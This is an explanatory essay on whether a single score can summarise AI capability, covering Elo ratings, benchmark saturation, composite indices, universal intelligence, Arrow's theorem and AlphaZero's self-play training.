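# Can one score summarise AI capability across intellectual work?

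## What a single capability score would have to do

A single capability score is one number meant to express how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is, so that anyone can rank two systems by comparing their numbers. Chess players have such a score. Each game ends in an undisputed win, loss or draw, and a long run of results shows who is stronger. Most intellectual work has no such clear result. A lawyer's memo may be accurate but badly organised, or cite the decisive precedent but miss the client's real problem, and two senior partners may disagree about which of two memos is better. A research plan has to balance originality against feasibility and cost, and its quality may not be clear for years. A single score would have to combine these qualities, but there is no agreed unit for adding them up.

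Computers passed the best human players at chess and Go, most famously when IBM's Deep Blue and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat champions. It is a separate question whether one number can summarise AI capability across law, medicine or research, which have no natural score. Another is whether the lack of a score slows AI in passing human experts in these fields or only makes it harder to tell when it has.

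### The Elo rating

The number that chess players use is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for the United States Chess Federation. It comes from wins, losses and draws, and it predicts how well one player will do against another. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A has 1,800 points and B has 1,600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316. Dividing 1 by 1.316 gives 0.76. Over a hundred games A should therefore collect about 76 points, perhaps from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. Only the difference enters the formula, so the prediction is the same for players rated 2,700 and 2,500.

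New results correct the ratings. Under the rules of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, a player's rating changes after a game by the difference between the actual and expected scores, multiplied by a factor. That factor is 20 for most established players below 2,400. If the 1,600 player above wins, the player gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points. A draw adds about 5.

The zero point of chess ratings is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating wouldn't change any predictions, so a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. Chess skill has parts, such as knowledge of openings and accurate calculation, but the result of a game already combines them, so nobody has to decide how much each should count. A legal memo has no such result, so whoever scores it has to decide how to weigh its parts.

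### Benchmarks, indices and baselines

AI researchers mostly compare systems using benchmarks instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes the typical one as a grab-bag of tasks with a rule such as the fraction completed. A system that answers 430 of 500 questions scores 86%. Most people read the 86% as evidence of something more general, such as reasoning or coding ability, and care little about the 500 questions themselves. Measurement theorists call a property like this, which nobody can observe directly, a construct. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and weighing scales, because a benchmark indirectly measures an abstract quality that has no definite metric.

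A composite index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Economists and statisticians have long built such indices to compare countries, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) records a standing dispute about them. "Aggregators" hold that a single summary figure can be meaningful and gets attention. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators, because they regard the weights as arbitrary. The weights can change which system ranks first. Say one system scores 90 in law and 50 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, the first system leads by 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts double, it trails by about 63 to 70. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite index from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*,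 they write that the assumption that one number cleanly captures capability is "of course not the case", but they adopt it to see how far the simplest approach will go.

Benchmarks also become saturated when top systems score so high that the results no longer tell them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) count a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best systems by the gap's standard error, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of questions. If R is that ratio, their saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error.

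How saturated a benchmark appears depends heavily on how much noise one assumes. For example, the best system on a 400-question benchmark might score 95% and the fifth best 92%. The squared standard error of the gap is the sum of s(1 − s)/n for the two scores s. By default, Akhtar and colleagues set n to the square root of the number of questions, here 20, so that a few huge benchmarks do not distort the comparison. The standard error is then about 7.8 percentage points and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With n at the full 400, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the index to 0.05, which counts as low saturation.

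Researchers compare a system with an expert baseline, which is the measured performance of skilled people on the same tasks. Systems can score above this baseline and still differ from one another, so it is not the benchmark's ceiling. Good baselines take work to produce. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. At least two people then attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI model to write the code. The baseline is the best human attempt at each task, which is a higher bar than the average attempt and tends to rise as more people try.

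To make sense of a claim that a system "beats experts", readers need to know who the experts were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers who include a human baseline to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. For experts, developers must also state their education or professional experience and their exact field, since a chemist is not an expert baseline for virology.

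The last basic term is the checkable task, one whose answer people or programs can judge right or wrong reliably and with little effort. A formal proof is a clear example, because a computer can verify every step. The AI researcher Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that solving a task and checking the solution can take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem in mathematics trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program. Anyone can look up whether the cases cited in a legal memo exist, but whether its advice is sound remains a matter of judgement.

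### Five claims about a score

People who argue about a single score for AI often run together five claims, which need different evidence.

1. Scores on different tasks rise and fall together.
2. Equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in capability.
3. One underlying ability causes the pattern in the scores.
4. People and AI systems fit on the same scale.
5. Having one clear score is what lets AI pass human experts quickly.

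**Scores that move together.** This requirement is the easiest to test. Researchers collect the results of many systems on many benchmarks and check whether the systems that do well on one also do well on the others. If so, they can extract a general factor, a statistical quantity that accounts for much of the shared variation. A stronger test is to hide the results of some benchmarks and try to predict them from the rest. Frequent reversals, such as one system beating another in law but losing to it in mathematics, would be evidence that scores don't move together.

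Newer systems tend to beat older ones at most things, so even a strong correlation across many years may largely reflect release dates. Comparing systems of the same age is more informative. Benchmarks are also not a random sample of intellectual work. Lizka suspects that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide about as much evidence as three independent data points.

A single general score is also in tension with scores for particular skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two classical requirements for measuring a capability. Tests of the same capability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that capability from others (discriminant validity). If mathematics tests agree with law tests as closely as they agree with each other, a single number loses little information, but it is doubtful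 that the mathematics tests measure anything specifically mathematical.

**Equal steps.** To show how far apart two systems are, and not just which is better, a score needs steps of equal size. Lizka's example is FrontierMath, a benchmark with 300 hard problems in its main tiers. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which could reflect a broad advance in mathematics or one new skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. Designers can also stretch any part of the scale by adding tasks of that difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab writes in a textbook on measuring AI that "a number is not yet a measurement". We can subtract one bathroom scale reading from another and trust the result, but we don't yet have grounds to do the same with leaderboard percentages.

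Claims that progress is speeding up, or that AI is halfway to expert level, depend on a score with equal steps, though the claim that one system is better than another does not. Elo ratings have equal steps in the sense that a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1 anywhere on the scale, ignoring draws. Comparable evidence for a benchmark would be that ten more points bring the same change in some outside outcome, such as hours of work saved, at the bottom of the scale and at the top. If a reasonable change in the mix of tasks turned an accelerating curve of scores over time into a flattening one, that would be evidence against equal steps.

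**One underlying ability.** Scores can move together for several reasons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes a case with four test items, two for each of two abilities, where all the scores are positively correlated. The two abilities may be separate but related, or a general ability may affect all four items, with something more specific added for each pair. With suitable parameters, the two theories imply exactly the same correlations, so collecting more scores of the same kind would never show which is right. In AI, there is another possible explanation. A developer who trains each new system on more law, code and mathematics will push all the scores up together, even if the skills have nothing in common.

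The chapter uses a causal standard from Denny Borsboom, a theorist of psychological measurement. A test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it produce the differences in scores. To test this, researchers would change a system's training in a way that should raise the supposed general ability, then measure its performance on tasks the training did not cover. Improvement across these tasks would support the claim that the score measures a general ability, though researchers would still need to rule out that the new training data contained something useful for each task. If only the trained area improved, that would count against the claim.

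**People and AI on one scale.** A student and an AI system could each answer 60 of 100 exam questions correctly but miss different ones. The student might miss the 40 hardest, while the system misses 40 scattered through the exam, including some that almost any student gets right. Despite their equal scores, we would have different expectations about what each will do next. The unevenness of AI systems is called jaggedness. They far exceed people on some tasks and fall short on others that people find similar or easier.

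*Position* (2025), which argues against using human tests on AI, gives the technical condition as measurement invariance, which means that a test's items must measure the same thing in people and in AI systems. Without it, either the test is flawed or the property itself differs between the two groups. Evidence for invariance would be that questions have roughly the same order of difficulty for both groups and that equal total scores predict equal performance on new tasks. Items that are much harder for one group than for the other, at the same overall ability, would be evidence against it. Comparing work directly requires less evidence. If judges who do not know the author prefer a system's contracts to those of experienced lawyers, the system has done better than those lawyers at drafting those contracts, but calling it "as good as a senior lawyer" would require more evidence.

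Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree. He has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A fast, accurate check allows more attempts and provides more information about each one, so AI should improve faster on tasks with a clear score.

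If Wei is right, AI should pass experts first on the tasks that are easiest to check, among tasks of similar difficulty, and a new automatic checker should speed up AI progress in a field that had none. It would count against him if AI passed experts just as quickly in work without a clear score, or stalled for years on tasks that can be checked perfectly. A fair comparison is hard because checkable fields may also attract more money and have more data, and people notice sooner that AI has passed the experts when the work is scored.

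Wei's argument concerns clear scores on individual tasks. To train a chess program, a developer needs to know who won each game, but doesn't need to put chess and contract law on a common scale. Wei could therefore be right about training even if every composite index were meaningless. A composite index might also rank systems well without affecting how fast they improve.

### Transfer, reuse and hidden progress

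Much then depends on how far success in checkable fields carries over to others, which can happen in two ways. One is transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another. For example, training on mathematics problems might make a system better at legal argument with no added legal training. The other is reusing a method, in which developers run the training procedure that worked for mathematics on legal tasks, with a new way of grading the answers.

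Skill transfer and reuse of a training method look much alike, since in both cases mathematics improves and then law does. If skills transfer, progress in fields where answers can be checked can also improve performance in other fields. If developers can only reuse the method, every field needs its own tasks and grading, and progress may be delayed in fields without a reliable way to grade. To tell the two apart, researchers can test the same system on law before and after it trains on mathematics, with everything else unchanged. Comparing successive commercial releases can't separate them, because developers change many things between releases.

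A lack of visible improvement is ambiguous too. Akhtar and colleagues use the word "stagnation" when the top systems' scores on a benchmark are statistically indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. The systems may have stopped improving on such tasks, or the scores may be too noisy, or the benchmark too insensitive or faulty, to show a difference. With legal memos, for example, if experienced graders often disagree, their disagreement can hide a modest improvement.

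Researchers can distinguish slow progress from poor measurement by testing the same systems with better methods. They can add graders, hide who wrote each memo, compare memos side by side, or follow the cases to see whether the advice held up. If newer systems now do better than older ones, the earlier test failed to detect real progress. If they still look alike on a test that easily separates junior lawyers from senior ones, slow progress becomes the better explanation.

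Scores can also mislead when they are consistent. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a coding benchmark whose designers took the questions from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change when someone repeats the test, and the benchmark passes every internal check. But the top-ranked systems are exactly the ones that had the site in their training data, and the benchmark measures their memory of the site's solutions.

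## Theory: when several abilities can be put in one order

### Dominance and weights

Some comparisons need no weights. If one system scores at least as high as another on every task, and higher on at least one, it dominates the other, and any average that gives every task a positive weight will put it ahead. Here are three imaginary systems:

| System | Law | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
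| A | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 50 |

A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other. With equal weights, B averages 65 and A about 63.3. If law counts double, A leads by 70 to 66.25. A overtakes B once law counts more than 1.25 times as much as each of the other tasks, and it is hard to imagine a good argument for a weight of 1.3 rather than 1.2.

Changing the marking scale, like changing the weights, can change whether A or B has the higher average. Suppose a stricter examiner marks the same mathematics papers and lowers A's score from 40 to 35, B's from 70 to 55 and C's from 35 to 32. B is still the best mathematician and C the worst, and the three tasks still count equally, but A now leads B by an average of about 61.7 to 60. Both still dominate C, because dominance depends only on the order within each task and the new scale keeps that order.

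Dominance becomes rare as the list of tasks grows. If results on different tasks were unrelated, one of two systems would beat the other on all of three tasks a quarter of the time, but on all of ten tasks once in 512 comparisons. Dominance is more common if systems that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but the strength of that tendency has to be measured.

### A lead that disappeared in a week

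The Intelligence Index, published by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several tests into one score. In September 2026, a change of tests erased the gap on the index between two of the strongest AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given the largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA v2, which tests economically valuable tasks from a range of occupations.

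Version 4.2 followed on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase, built around simulated business projects that last several weeks, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, because the top models had saturated it. It also halved the weight of GDPval-AA. Three days later, version 4.3 replaced two more tests. The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber reported the scores under each version:

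| Index version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

In the last step, Artificial Analysis kept the weights of its four categories and replaced only tests that carried 15% of the total. One of the new tests was Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which a model works through a computer's command line. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Fable 52.0%. At a weight of 10%, that 7.1-point gap is worth 0.7 points on the index. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Neither model dominates the other, so which one is ahead depends on the choice of tests and weights.

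The firm said it wanted harder, more realistic tasks and more private questions that developers can't train their models on, reasons unrelated to which model was leading. These are good reasons, and the harder tests also explain why both scores fell. But anyone who compared Fable's 66 from the start of the month with another model's 60 from the end of it would have been badly misled.

A test's influence on the index depends on how its results are scaled as well as on its official weight. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, which Artificial Analysis has to convert before it can average them with percentages. It currently subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 percentage points. At AA-Briefcase's official weight of 15%, that lead adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double this to 1.5 points without changing the official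 weight. Version 5.0, in October, dropped four of the tests behind the September tie and gave each of four categories a weight of 25%. Equal weights still reflect a choice by the firm, because it decides how to draw the categories.

The tie also leaves out price. Fable cost an average of $7.63 per task to run, and Astra cost $3.26. Astra dominates for a buyer who cares only about the index score and price, but a buyer who wants help with long business projects might still prefer Fable.

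### A score that covers every possible task

Could a score avoid arbitrary weights by including every possible task and deriving the weights from a principle? Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a score in 2007 and called it universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

Here π is an agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess against a fixed opponent. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

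The weights come from K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent scores well by collecting reward in many environments, and simple ones count most. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every environment, but practical tests might approximate it.

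The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. For many purposes the choice of language hardly matters, because switching languages changes K by at most the fixed length of a translator between them. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is an exponent. If a change of language shortens an environment's program by 100 bits, that environment's weight rises by a factor of 2^100.

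In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close as we like to the maximum. They choose a machine whose shortest programs describe an environment that rewards an agent normally as long as it does exactly what the foolish agent would do, and never again after its first deviation. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises the score for one reference machine, can come close to the minimum under another machine built in a similar way. Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, since for every agent there is an environment that rewards its particular choices.

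These languages seem absurdly contrived, as a defender of universal intelligence could reply, and the result doesn't show that two sensible languages would rank a chess program and a thermostat differently. But there is no accepted definition of a sensible language. Until there is, anyone using the formula must still make an arbitrary choice, of a language instead of weights.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* accepts that general intelligence means achieving many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, but argues that any way of reducing it to one quantity is arbitrary. On this view, an AI system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, and a high score on an IQ test does not justify assuming that the system has broad abilities elsewhere.

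### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no system can be better than another in general. David Wolpert proved a version for machine learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search and optimisation in 1997. The theorems show, roughly, that all methods do equally well on average on unseen cases if every possible problem is given equal weight.

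For example, a method might be given the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and have to guess the third. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for four of the eight possible strings, and so is the rule "switch to the other digit". No rule can do better, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and 1 in another.

The assumption of equal weights matters a great deal because almost all possible strings are noise. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Contracts, proofs and medical records are full of regularities, and a system that has learned to use them can beat one that hasn't on every task that anyone would pay for. Worse results on an enormous number of meaningless problems offset this advantage, but nobody will ever set those problems.

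The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's score because it gives more weight to simple environments. They do show that any claim about general ability assumes something about which tasks are likely or important. But two reasonable people might make similar assumptions, and even if they didn't, they might still put two systems in the same order.

### Benchmarks as voters

Another way to avoid weighing points in law against points in mathematics is to discard the points and keep only the order of the systems on each task. Elections work like this when voters rank the candidates, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that there is no fully satisfactory way to combine such rankings. He asked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking and meets two more conditions:

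- If every voter prefers X to Y, then X ranks above Y overall.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two, and not on what they think of some third candidate.

With three or more candidates, the only rules that do all this are dictatorships, in which the result always follows one particular voter.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied the theorem to AI benchmarks in 2024, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates. A dictator is then a single task whose ranking determines the benchmark's overall ranking. Majority voting among tasks can produce a loop instead of a ranking. If the first task ranks three models X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three tasks.

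Average rank is a common alternative that always gives a consistent order, but it breaks the second condition. In the first table, system A comes first in law and writing and second in mathematics, so its ranks add up to 4. System B's add up to 5. The lower total wins, so A leads, although B has the higher average score. If two systems are added, one scoring 50, 60 and 45 and the other 45, 55 and 40, B beats both at everything, so its total stays at 5. But both beat A at mathematics, so A falls to fourth there and its total rises to 6. B now leads, although neither A's scores nor B's have changed.

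Zhang and Hardt tested whether this happens in practice, using seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. For each they measured diversity, meaning how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models, and sensitivity, meaning how far the overall ranking moves after changes that should not matter. The more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. A benchmark made of twenty similar tasks gives a stable ranking but covers few abilities. One score for all intellectual work would need a broad benchmark, and the ranking from such a benchmark may depend on which other models are in it.

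Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to averages of scores, since his voters submit only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that using numbers escapes the theorem only if the numbers are comparable between voters. For a benchmark, somebody therefore has to decide how many points in mathematics a point in law is worth, a decision that rankings were supposed to avoid.

The theorem also requires a rule to work for every possible set of rankings. If real models rank in nearly the same order on nearly all tasks, the sets of rankings that cause trouble may rarely occur. The theorem would then be a weaker objection to a single score, at least for models that are far apart in ability.

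### Capability and generality as two numbers

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested in 2021 that part of the problem is using one number to measure two things. They proposed reporting capability (roughly, the difficulty of the tasks a system can do) separately from generality (how consistently it does all tasks up to that difficulty).

Their method starts by arranging tasks by difficulty, h. For each level of difficulty, ψ(h) is the share of tasks the system gets right. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, counting each level of difficulty equally, then

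spread = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)) and generality = 1 / spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The three systems below have the same capability and would also have the same average score on a test with equally many tasks at each level:

| What the system solves | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | infinite |
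| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

One number is enough to compare perfectly general systems. If two systems each solve every task up to some difficulty limit and none beyond it, the one with the higher limit can do everything the other can. As generality falls, capability becomes a less reliable guide to which tasks a system can do, so a generality score indicates how far to rely on the capability score.

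Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and argue that evaluation should rest on generality rather than intelligence. They separate three assumptions that are often made together: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks represents what matters, and that a real property called intelligence produces the results. They argue that only the first is necessary. A system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average score as one that fails only on the hardest. They think a curve of performance against difficulty can show the difference without assuming a hidden property behind it.

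The argument against relying on an average is sound, but the formula proposed with it can rate a stronger system as less general. It redefines spread as how widely a system's successes scatter around their average difficulty, and treats a larger spread as less generality. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 then has a spread of about 9.1, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a spread of about 3.2, although neither has gaps. The original formula gives both a spread of zero.

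Both versions need a scale of difficulty. Researchers can build one from features of the tasks, such as how many steps a task has or how much a solver must hold in memory, or from how many people or systems fail at each task. The choice affects which people or systems look general. If human failure rates set the scale, a system that finds hard proofs but misreads simple diagrams has a success rate that doesn't fall steadily as difficulty rises. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found one set of tasks, built from simple artificial environments, on which the machines were more general than the people.

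### An order without equal steps

Even if we agree on the order of the systems, the steps between them may be unequal, which is why some critics say that charts of AI progress have no good y-axis. We can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others without changing the order, but doing so can make steady progress look like an explosion or a slowdown.

The intervals on the Epoch Capabilities Index come from a formula. In simplified form, a system's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates systems, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. When α is 1, a score of 27% puts a system's capability one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above.

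We could also define c = e^C and d = e^D. The same expected score is then c^α / (c^α + d^α). This version fits every result exactly as well as the old one, so we couldn't use any benchmark result to determine which scale is the true one. Systems at 1, 2 and 3 on the original scale are at about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. The two steps between them are equal on the original scale, but on the new scale the second step is about 2.7 times as large as the first.

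These two ways of writing the formula roughly correspond to two well-known kinds of chart, one showing a capability index and the other showing time horizons. The research organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, so a constant gain on the underlying scale multiplies the time horizon by a constant factor. The same run of models can therefore look like a straight line on the capability index and an exponential curve on the time horizon chart.

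Taking time horizons literally as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes would make this single update a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is about 1.3 doublings, while the climb from one minute to 293 took more than eight. The logarithmic description sounds more sensible, but that is a judgement about what we mean by capability, and we can't prove it from the data.

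The numbers can still be useful. We can test a prediction that time horizons will double by a certain date. We can also often put gaps in order without measuring them exactly. For example, the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was clearly larger than the gap between two versions of one model released a few months apart. And a scale can improve. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings between their fixed points. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that gave them a reason to prefer one scale, but there is no comparable theory of AI capability yet.

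### The dispute over a spectrum of intelligence

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a single line of intelligence from simple animals through people to superhuman machines. They argue that intelligence is not well defined, especially between species, and that nobody can measure it on a one-dimensional scale. Because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, Narayanan and Kapoor think human intelligence has no coherent place on a spectrum. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment, which they think comes largely from technology.

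The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that things can still be ranked when they differ on many dimensions. The dimensions may correlate, and may be reducible to fewer. She gives the example that people are smarter than mice. People aren't better than mice on every dimension, since mice have a better sense of smell, but few would hesitate to rank people higher overall.

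Suppose two abilities follow bell curves across systems, with correlation r. If we pick two systems at random, the one ahead in the first ability is also ahead in the second with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is about 67% for a correlation of 0.5 and 86% for 0.9, so at 0.9 the two abilities still order about one pair in seven differently. The order is much more likely to match when the gap between the systems is large. If the correlation is 0.9 and one system leads by two standard deviations in the first ability, it will also lead in the second more than 99% of the time.

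Correlation therefore supports oliviahelens on people and mice, and probably on AI models that are several years apart, but much less on Fable 5.1 and Astra. We also can't assume that the correlation is strong. Dhar and colleagues compared results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with results on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that models with higher puzzle scores did not reliably do better in the votes. We need statistics to determine whether a general factor accounts for most of the variation across a wider range of benchmarks.

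Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help. Oliviahelens objects that this is roughly true by construction, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. She is right that this comparison can hardly ever favour the machine. Comparing an AI system working alone with a person using the same system would be more informative. If experts using the system do no better on a task than the system alone, they no longer add anything to that task.

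## Games: how a clear result helped machines pass the best players

Chess programs passed the best human players around the turn of the century, and Go programs did so in 2016 and 2017. In both games, a computer can tell who has won without human judgement. The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate, which is similar to Wei's verifier's law.

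When a computer can count the result of a game, developers can use that result to train a program automatically, and the program can practise against itself for as long as they are willing to pay for the computing. A clear result also gives a search through possible moves a definite goal, and it lets developers detect improvements too small for an expert to notice. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), shows how these advantages work together.

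### How AlphaZero learned

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero the rules of each game but no human games and no advice about strategy. Its main component is a neural network that takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability p for each possible move. The other is a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the final result. The network starts with random settings, so its first estimates are worthless. Training then repeats four steps:

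1. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions so far, but also tries moves it has rarely explored. The share of simulations that goes to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. The program uses these probabilities to choose a move, and plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
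3. The rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The program adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For each position, the adjustment aims to reduce this error:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large network weights

If the network valued a position at 0.6 and the player went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. With an estimate of −0.6, it would have been 0.16. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search. If the network gave a good move 10% and the search gave it 60%, training raises the network's 10%. The next search then starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

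The result of one game is weak evidence about any single position in it, because a player who was winning may have blundered forty moves later. Such blunders average out over many games, and AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate them. No group of experts could have graded that many games. Because AlphaZero played against itself, its opponent was never much stronger or weaker than it was.

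After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match it then won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero had learned to search far more selectively.

The developers of AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, used match results to detect small gains. After each round of training, the new version played the best earlier one and replaced it only if it won 55% of the games, a lead of about 35 Elo points. If the two versions were equally strong, the new one would win 55% of 400 games by luck only about one time in 40. To get the same assurance about a program that writes legal memos, a developer would need experts to compare 400 pairs of memos after each round. AlphaZero dropped this check and kept updating one network,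 so detecting each gain was useful but not essential.

AlphaZero had a perfect simulator as well as a clear result. A computer can use the rules to work out, in a tiny fraction of a second, exactly what position follows from any sequence of moves. A drug trial can have a result as clear as a chess game's, but it takes years and nobody can replay it a million times. Since board games have both a clear result and a perfect simulator, their history doesn't show how much each helped machines pass the best players.

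The training signal was not new either. Silver and colleagues describe NeuroChess, a 1995 program that also learned to predict the result of the game. It won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. The result of a chess game was just as clear in 1995 as in 2017, but AlphaZero had a much larger network, a different kind of search and far more computing power.

Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for all three games but trained a separate copy from scratch for each. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a game-playing program can be both general and strong. However, only the training method was general. Skill did not transfer between games, so the copy that mastered chess could not play Go.

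### Decades to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has estimated how long machines took to get from human beginner level to the level of the best players. The table combines its dates with some well-known milestones in between.

| Game | Beginner | Master or strong amateur | Champion | Beginner to champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1983 | 1997 (match) or 2006 (rating) | 40 or 49 years |
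| Go | Before 1987 | About 2012 | 2016–2017 | About 30 years or more |
| Checkers | About 1956 | 1990 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | Not shown | About 20 years to high professional |

The chess machine Belle earned the US title of master in 1983, 26 years after the first complete chess program. In 1997 Deep Blue, which used 480 specially designed chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. Six games are too few to separate two players of similar strength, so AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2006, when the program Rybka had a rating of 2,902 and Kasparov, the top-rated human, had 2,851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the best program on ordinary home computers had a rating of 1,631 in 1984 and passed human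 level by 2005.

Based on AI Impacts' figures, the best programs gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the top rating was 3,558. The early ratings are rough, and people and computers mostly play in separate pools, so we can't compare their ratings exactly. But there is no sign that progress stalled or sped up sharply when programs reached human level.

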